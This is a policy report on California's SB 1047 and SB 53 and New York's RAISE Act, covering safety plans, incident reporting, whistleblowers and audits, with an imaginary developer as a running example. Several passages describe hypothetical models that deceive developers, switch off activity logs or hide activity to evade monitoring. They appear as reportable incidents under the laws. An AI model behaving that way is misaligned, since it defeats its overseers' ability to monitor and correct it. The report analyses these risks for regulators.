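TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, noted in their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were based in California. Newsom had cited the same figure as a reason to regulate the industry carefully, but the sponsors argued that it made the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

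Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, but he wanted it to be based on empirical evidence, and he asked a group of experts to help.

### The expert report and "trust but verify"

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the work, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bommasani and colleagues, its main writers, circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June. They took no position on any particular bill.

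They summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They argued that developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on that knowledge and require them to publish more of it, but outsiders must be able to check what they publish. Disclosure was already poor. On a 2024 index of openness, fourteen major developers averaged 47% for risks, 31% for the measures taken against those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

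Newsom had asked for evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of severe risks had grown since the veto. Much of it came from the developers. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks. Such reports are fairly credible because a company gains little by exaggerating the danger of its own product, but they cannot show how many worrying results companies did not report.

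### Lessons from tobacco and other industries

Tobacco is the starkest of the historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues use to argue for outside checks. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous", and weak federal regulation displaced stronger state efforts. After decades of harm, lawsuits forced the companies to reveal what they knew, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

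The oil industry behaved similarly. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers this evidence much earlier.

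Some reviewers of the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, since they publish safety plans and test results voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the motives may differ. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often companies deceive the public, because Bommasani and colleagues picked industries already known to have done so. Still, the cases may understate the difficulty with AI. Doctors could count deaths among smokers without the tobacco companies' help, and scientists could build their own climate models, but nobody outside Larch can run the biology test on a model that Larch has not released.

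In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of all machines on the early internet within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but by the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this history that governments should act while a technology is still taking shape. They answer the fear that safety rules stifle an industry with the example of seat belts, which the federal government required in new cars in 1968 despite car makers' opposition. The rule did not make cars unaffordable or American manufacturers less competitive.

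### What the experts recommended

On third-party assessment, Bommasani and colleagues focused mainly on independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research on their models, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. They favoured a "safe harbor", a legal protection for public-interest safety research like the one cybersecurity testers have. They also wanted a way to pass findings to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. When a developer cites an outside test, it should disclose how long the testers had, how much access they received and whether it paid them.

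Independent researchers mostly see models already available to the public, whereas the SB 1047 auditor would have seen Larch's internal records but had Larch as its client. The experts supported third-party auditing in general but did not recommend a compulsory annual audit, so they left open how to combine independence with access to internal records.

They proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The state should begin with a short, precise list of reportable events, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones, and expand it as it learns. It should share the reports with agencies that have relevant expertise, and could keep them confidential to protect company secrets.

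They acknowledged that incident reporting needs staff to investigate the reports, and that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as it has been for adverse reactions to vaccines. Reporting works best when the company and the regulator both want to fix the problem, so it is least dependable when an incident would embarrass the company. They also suggested that a developer could be exempt from compulsory incident reports if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would increase the state's reliance on developers, and the state would lose the reports most likely to reveal that the tests had missed something.

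Most whistleblower protections cover employees who report that their employer has broken the law. But if the law does not require a company to follow its own safety plan, an employee who learns that it released a model without doing so may have no illegal act to report. The experts therefore suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting good-faith reports of danger, and weigh whether to cover contractors, since wider coverage costs companies more. SB 1047 would have protected such reports and covered contractors.

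## California's SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety plans, but it sets no minimum level of safety for their models. California still had no such standard in November 2026, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

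### Who the law covers

According to the statute's text in AGORA, operations from both the original training run and later training count toward the threshold of 10^26. If Larch, the imaginary developer, builds a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

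The $500 million threshold for large frontier developers applies to revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small laboratory therefore counts as a large developer if the corporation that owns it has more than $500 million in revenue.

The act doesn't require a developer to tell the state how many operations it used, so a company just below the threshold doesn't have to show how it calculated its total. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that the law covers a model. Only the legislature can make the changes.

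SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't claim this exception for its model's advice on pathogens just because another company's chatbot gives the same advice. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion damage threshold.

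### The safety plan

The act lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's safety plan must cover, several of which concern testing and release. The plan must describe how the developer sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which protections it applies based on the results, and how it reviews the results and protections before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess the risks and protections.

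The remaining topics are mostly about how the company runs itself:

- how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it makes sure that staff carry out the plan
- when it updates the plan, and when it considers a model changed enough to need a new transparency report
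- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

On each topic, the developer describes its own approach. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that handled the bill, as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols". Larch could even write a biology threshold without a number.

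However, Larch must follow the plan after publishing it. This is the main difference between SB 53 and earlier voluntary pledges. If Larch promises in the plan to run a test with forty graduates and runs it with twelve, it has broken the law even if the model never harms anyone.

The same duty gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring a plan specific enough for an outsider to judge. An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their methods "in specific detail", but the legislature deleted those words in September 2025, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, *SB 53* (2025).

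Larch can also change its plan. It must review the plan at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification. Larch could raise its threshold from a doubling to a tripling because the old threshold was scientifically poor, or because its newest model had just crossed it, and give the same explanation either way. Readers would at least see that the threshold had changed and could ask why. But the 30-day window appears to allow Larch to weaken the plan, release a model under the weaker version, and publish the change afterwards.

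### Transparency reports and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report has to include only basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

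A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how involved outside evaluators were, and the other steps it took under its plan. It can include this in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

A summary can omit how close a model came to a threshold and how few people took the test. Suppose that 11 of the 20 graduates using Larch's model succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 using only the internet. The ratio is 1.8, so the model is below the threshold. One more success in the first group would have made the ratio exactly 2 and put the model over. The act does not specify whether Larch must publish the scores, so Larch could report only that the model did not reach the threshold.

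The transparency report is due only when a developer makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's own staff does not need one. Instead, every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives Cal OES in writing, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act does not specify how often the developer must carry out these assessments or what they must include.

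Cal OES mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, but it also houses the state's centre for coordinating cybersecurity. It must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. The act does not give Cal OES access to the models, so it can read Larch's account of an internal model but cannot test the model.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full safety plan. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, but the unredacted version should still exist if the attorney general sues and asks a court for it, because the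 developer has to keep it.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their plans. Neither rule covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. If a scoring error led Larch to report that its model was below the threshold, Larch would probably not have broken these rules. It might have broken them if its staff had found the error before publication. To tell these cases apart, the attorney general would need to know what Larch's staff knew and when.

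### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The act defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
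- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Deception by a model is the only kind of safety incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer has nothing to report under this definition until someone is hurt. Earlier drafts made the theft itself reportable. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an amendment on 5 September 2025 limited reporting to events that caused injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that theft of weights could enable catastrophic outcomes.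 Stolen weights can't be recalled, so a report made after an injury comes too late for the most useful response.

The definition also leaves out most financial and digital damage. If a model broke into another company's network and did $20 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

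Deception is the hardest kind of incident to see from outside the company. Suppose a developer's engineers find that an internal model has been switching off its activity logs and hiding this. The developer then has to decide whether the behavior demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If it decides that it doesn't, nobody outside the company will probably learn about the episode.

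The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report if it learns more. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

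Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports, but can choose whether to review the public's.

Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule would not have to require that California receive any reports. The state could then punish a developer for breaking the federal rule, but might never receive the reports that would reveal the violation.

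### Confidential reports and public summaries

California's public records law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from disclosure. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised, combined information. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, and publishing some details could help an attacker. But a summary that lists no incidents would be as hard to interpret as an employer's silence under New York City's hiring law.

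### Whistleblowers

An employee who reads Larch's internal logs could correct a misleading report. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence them for reporting that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include Cal OES, even though it receives the incident reports.

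If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to an action such as their dismissal, the company must meet the demanding standard of proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if they win. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* interprets these provisions as a private right of action, meaning a whistleblower can sue without waiting for the attorney general.

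Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must update each complainant monthly and share complaints with directors and officers every quarter, but must withhold each complaint from any director or officer accused in it.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected many more whistleblowers, including contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Companies often hire contractors to attack a model and look for flaws. The act does not protect these contractors, even though they may see the most alarming results.

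California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including employees outside the safety team who don't meet SB 53's definition. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large frontier developer to ignore its own plan, so the general law covers a software engineer at such a company who reports that it skipped a promised test. The engineer does not have SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law.

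### Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its plan. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so the total fine for skipping several tests is uncertain.

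The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Bad publicity would probably cost them more. The fines in SB 1047 were much larger, but most applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for a broken promise alone, which makes it easier to act before a disaster.

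The attorney general also needs staff to do this work. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need about $2 million a year for eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, along with outside consultants. The department said it could not do the work without new funding. Its estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job the final act gave to Cal OES.

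Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, avoid false statements and publish a basic transparency report, but the act's fines apply only to large frontier developers.

### A company that grows past $500 million

Suppose Larch trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in 2027, after earning $300 million in 2026. The model is over the compute threshold, so Larch is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer.

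In 2027 Larch must publish the basic transparency report, but it does not have to mention the biology test there. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It may not retaliate against covered employees and must inform them of their rights. It does not have to write a safety plan, set up an anonymous complaints channel or send Cal OES internal-use summaries. If it hides an incident, the attorney general cannot seek SB 53's $1 million fine.

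In June 2027 Larch's sales for the year pass $500 million. The act's threshold applies to sales in the previous calendar year, so Larch becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. From that day it must have a published safety plan covering its frontier models and must follow it, with no grace period. It must also send Cal OES summaries of its internal-use assessments and open the anonymous channel, and it can be fined for violations.

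Larch must publish the fuller transparency report only when it releases another frontier model or substantially modifies the old one. If it does neither, it never has to publish risk assessments for the model it released in 2027, even though millions of people may be using it. The model's risks have not changed since December. If a corporation with $250 million in revenue had bought Larch in 2026, Larch would have had all the heavier duties from the start of 2027, because the two companies' combined revenue was $550 million.

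### Who can verify each duty

For a large frontier developer, the table separates who sets the standard from who checks whether the developer meets it.

| Duty | Who sets the standard | Who measures | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determining whether the act applies | The legislature | The developer counts its own operations and revenue | A company that rented out the chips could confirm the count, but the act does not ask it to |
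| Publishing a safety plan | The legislature chooses the topics, the developer the content | Any reader | Anyone |
| Following the plan | The developer | The developer's staff | Employees, or the attorney general with internal records |
| Justifying a change to the plan | The developer | The developer | Anyone can compare the versions, but only insiders know the real reason |
| Publishing basic facts about a model | The legislature | The developer | Anyone who uses the model, for most of the facts |
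| Summarising risk assessments | The developer, in its plan | The developer, or evaluators it chooses | Someone with the test records; outsiders can run their own tests after release |
| Summarising internal-use risk | The developer | The developer | Employees; Cal OES sees only the summary |
| Reporting incidents | The legislature | The developer decides whether an event qualifies | The public may notice injuries, but usually only insiders can see deception by a model |
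| Justifying redactions | The legislature | The developer | Someone with the original document |
| Making truthful statements | The legislature | The attorney general, then a court | A court with internal records |
| Protecting whistleblowers | The legislature | The employee who suffers retaliation, then a court | A court |

Outside evaluators could check whether a developer meets several of these duties, but the act does not require a developer to use any. Larch's plan must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must state the extent to which they were involved. Larch could comply by writing in both documents that it relied entirely on its own staff. Readers could hold that against Larch, which gives it some reason to use outside evaluators. But Larch would choose them, decide how much time and access they had, and summarise their findings.

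### The audit clause and its removal

SB 53 required an outside check for part of the summer of 2025. The bill began in January as a much smaller measure to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. After the expert report came out in June, Senator Scott Wiener added requirements for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports, which he announced on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

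Wiener then agreed to add audits at the request of Bauer-Kahan's committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The committee knew that there were few qualified auditors and no settled auditing standards. It argued that a legal requirement would create demand for auditors, and it delayed the first audits until 2030 to give the market time to grow.

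From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety plan and identified any passages too unclear for anyone to judge compliance, which would have discouraged vague promises. The auditor's team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models.

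The audit clause dropped from SB 53 was still weaker than the one in SB 1047. The developer would have kept the full report and given the attorney general only a "high-level summary". The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its plan, but not whether the plan was adequate. Because the clause would not have applied until 2030, keeping it would not have changed how the state checked developers in the law's first four years.

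The committee approved the bill 9 to 0 with the audits included. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry before an Assembly Appropriations Committee vote that Friday. The 17 July version of the bill includes the audit clause, but the next version, from 2 September, does not, according to CalMatters' record and the dates in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025).

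More cuts followed on 5 September. A second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), was prepared for a hearing on 11 September. It lists the main changes since July and attributes them to "opposition concerns", but does not record who asked for each one. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

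Several of the other cuts also made developers harder to check. The July text would have required developers to publish their internal-use risk assessments, which now go to Cal OES as confidential summaries. Developers would also have had to disclose how much time and access their outside evaluators had, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits developers had placed on their public statements. In their plans, developers would have had to state to what extent outsiders could reproduce their tests.

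The July text also counted the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds as a reportable incident. If Larch's model had doubled the graduates' success rate, Larch would have had to tell the state within 15 days, even if it never released the model. Under the final act, Larch might include this result in a later summary of internal-use risk to Cal OES, but it has no separate duty to report it.

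The legislature also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The September text added the basic transparency report for smaller frontier developers, so not all the changes favoured the industry. The committee approved the new version 12 to 1. The full Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, as LegiScan records, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day.

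### Developers' positions

Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the committee's September list of supporters. In its letter, the company said it preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By this account, the bill would change little at a careful company in its first year, but would be valuable later by preventing companies from dropping their safety plans.

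OpenAI signalled its opposition to the rules California was pursuing but did not name SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members include companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the bill. A trade group's position does not show what each member thinks, but none of these three companies registered support for the bill.

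The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They argued that it should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. The expert report had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The objection is strong, as Larch's model shows, but it supports giving smaller developers more duties, which the trade groups did not propose in detail. Wiener told the September hearing that he did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI.

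The trade groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. The July draft had given companies 30 days to fix a first minor violation, but the final act gives them no time to do so. It does tie the fine to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a late document could be less than $1 million. The groups also worried that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The act partly addresses this by requiring only a short statement at first and allowing amendments later.

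They worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the quarterly internal-use summaries from Cal OES. More detail would increase both that risk and the summaries' value to the state as a check on the developer.

At the September hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position on the bill. He replied that he could not speak for them.

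## New York's RAISE Act and the federal challenge to state laws

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. The bill that state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March required outside audits every year. The version that the legislature passed in June dropped the audits but barred developers from releasing models that were too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewritten law drops the ban as well. It closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By then the federal government will have spent more than a year trying to displace state AI laws.

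### The bill as introduced

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it on 27 March, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It would have required each company to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor would see unredacted material, list any failures and assess whether the people responsible for compliance had real authority. The company would publish the report with redactions, and the attorney general could demand the full version.

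This was close to the audit in California's vetoed SB 1047 and shared its weakness, which was that the developer would have chosen its own auditor. The bill called for an "independent audit" but didn't define independence.

The bill also required a safety plan specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. It protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

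The maximum fine was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. It would have been calculated from spending that the developer itself reported to the attorney general.

### The text passed in June 2025

The Senate passed the bill on 12 June (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). The text that passed, published as *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), no longer contained the audits, the employee protections or the requirement for a specific plan. It also replaced the percentage fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This made no difference for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, but for one that had spent $2 billion, it cut the maximum for a first violation from $100 million to $10 million.

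The June text still prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or crimes committed by a model. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. Larch, the imaginary developer with the biology test, therefore could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its own engineers.

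Larch would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general could have demanded the safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required.

### Signing a bill and then rewriting it

New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes a second bill making changes that the governor and legislative leaders have already agreed on. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The governor has a good deal of power over the text because he or she can otherwise veto the bill. California has no such custom, so Newsom's administration had to negotiate over SB 53 before the final vote.

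Hochul explained her conditions in a memorandum when she signed the RAISE Act. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism is fair for phrases such as "unreasonable risk", which courts would have had to interpret without any earlier cases about AI. The amendments could have better defined the obligations she thought too vague, but they mostly removed them.

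The Assembly passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. Before then, lawyers advised companies to prepare for the negotiated version, which was not yet law. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, for instance, analysed that version rather than the one Hochul had already signed. The earlier text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, so it appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendments replaced it and moved the start to 2027.

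### What the amendments changed

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the entire signed text. The table compares the new text with the two earlier versions.

| | March 2025 bill | June 2025 text | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
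| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | The same | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
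| State access to the full safety plan | On request | On request, apart from redactions required by federal law | No express right |
| Maximum fine (first violation, then later ones) | 5% of computing cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |

The removal of the release ban matters most. Suppose Larch's model triples the graduates' success rate in the biology test, and Larch releases it without a filter. Under the June text, the attorney general could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk, even if Larch's plan allowed it. Under the amended law, the attorney general has to show that Larch broke its own plan, misled the public or failed to publish or report something. If the plan permitted the release and Larch described the result accurately, it has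 probably done none of these things.

The June text also required the plan's protections to be reasonable and, if they worked, to "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm," so a court could have found a plan inadequate. The amended law instead lists the same ten topics as SB 53 and lets the developer decide how to handle each one.

Basing coverage on revenue instead of spending helps young companies with large investors. If Larch earns $300 million a year and has spent $150 million training frontier models, it would have been subject to every duty in the June text, but under the amended law it needs no safety plan. One advantage of the new test is that falling computing prices no longer shrink the law's coverage, as they would have under SB 1047.

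The amendments also removed a provision on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can transfer much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. The June text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law counts only computing operations, so a capable distilled model can stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

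The amended law is stricter in one respect, its rule on false or misleading statements. The June text prohibited them only when a developer made them knowingly. The new text adopts California's broader rule, under which a careless statement can also break the law.

### Differences from California's law

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety plans and transparency reports as identical. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also match. A developer can therefore write one plan for both states, though a small difference in wording could matter. New York requires the plan to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's legislature removed similar words from SB 53. If New York's attorney general enforces that phrase, a plan that satisfies California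 might be too vague for New York.

The best-known difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York's period also starts earlier, when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Larch's engineers find on a Monday that a model has been hiding its activity from them, Larch can't spend three weeks debating whether the event formally qualifies. But the state would need Larch's internal messages to show what the engineers knew that Monday.

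New York copied California's list of reportable incidents, so its shorter reporting deadline does not cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The June version of New York's bill would have required developers to report such a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that follows an equivalent federal reporting rule might send the state no reports. New York closed this gap by requiring such a developer to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. New York also requires large developers to summarize internal-use risk every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule, whereas California lets them choose any reasonable schedule.

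The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections or anonymous complaints channel, so employees in New York must rely on general employment law. This omission is serious because the act depends on what developers report about themselves.

### What the new office can check

New York created a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, while California assigned its reports to Cal OES, an emergency agency with other duties. Large developers fund the New York office through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

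A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A developer that does not file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year. That is very little for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, although the attorney general may be able to seek the larger fines as well.

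The statement should make clearer whom the law covers, though it contains nothing about how safe a model is. Under New York City's hiring law, outsiders could not tell who was covered. The new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so if a well-known developer is missing, the public and the attorney general will at least know which company to ask.

The office will receive incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It can pass both to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Both are exempt from New York's public records law, as California's reports are from its own. From 1 January 2028 the office must publish an annual report containing combined, anonymised information about incidents, along with any changes to the law it recommends.

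The office's most important power may be to write rules. The law lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, and gives as examples reporting what happened after an incident and sending safety plans to the office. A rule could perhaps require Larch to report how many graduates took its biology test and how many succeeded, so the office could see how close the model had come to the threshold.

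Even so, the numbers would come from Larch. The law does not mention inspections, government testing of models or compulsory audits, and a rule requiring an audit would stretch a power to ask for "reporting or publication". Only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million and $3 million fines, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority over rules and enforcement as broad. The office itself can impose penalties only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees. It could become much better informed than Cal OES, but it would still depend on developers for its information.

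### What an executive order can do to a state law

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws before California or New York had one in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

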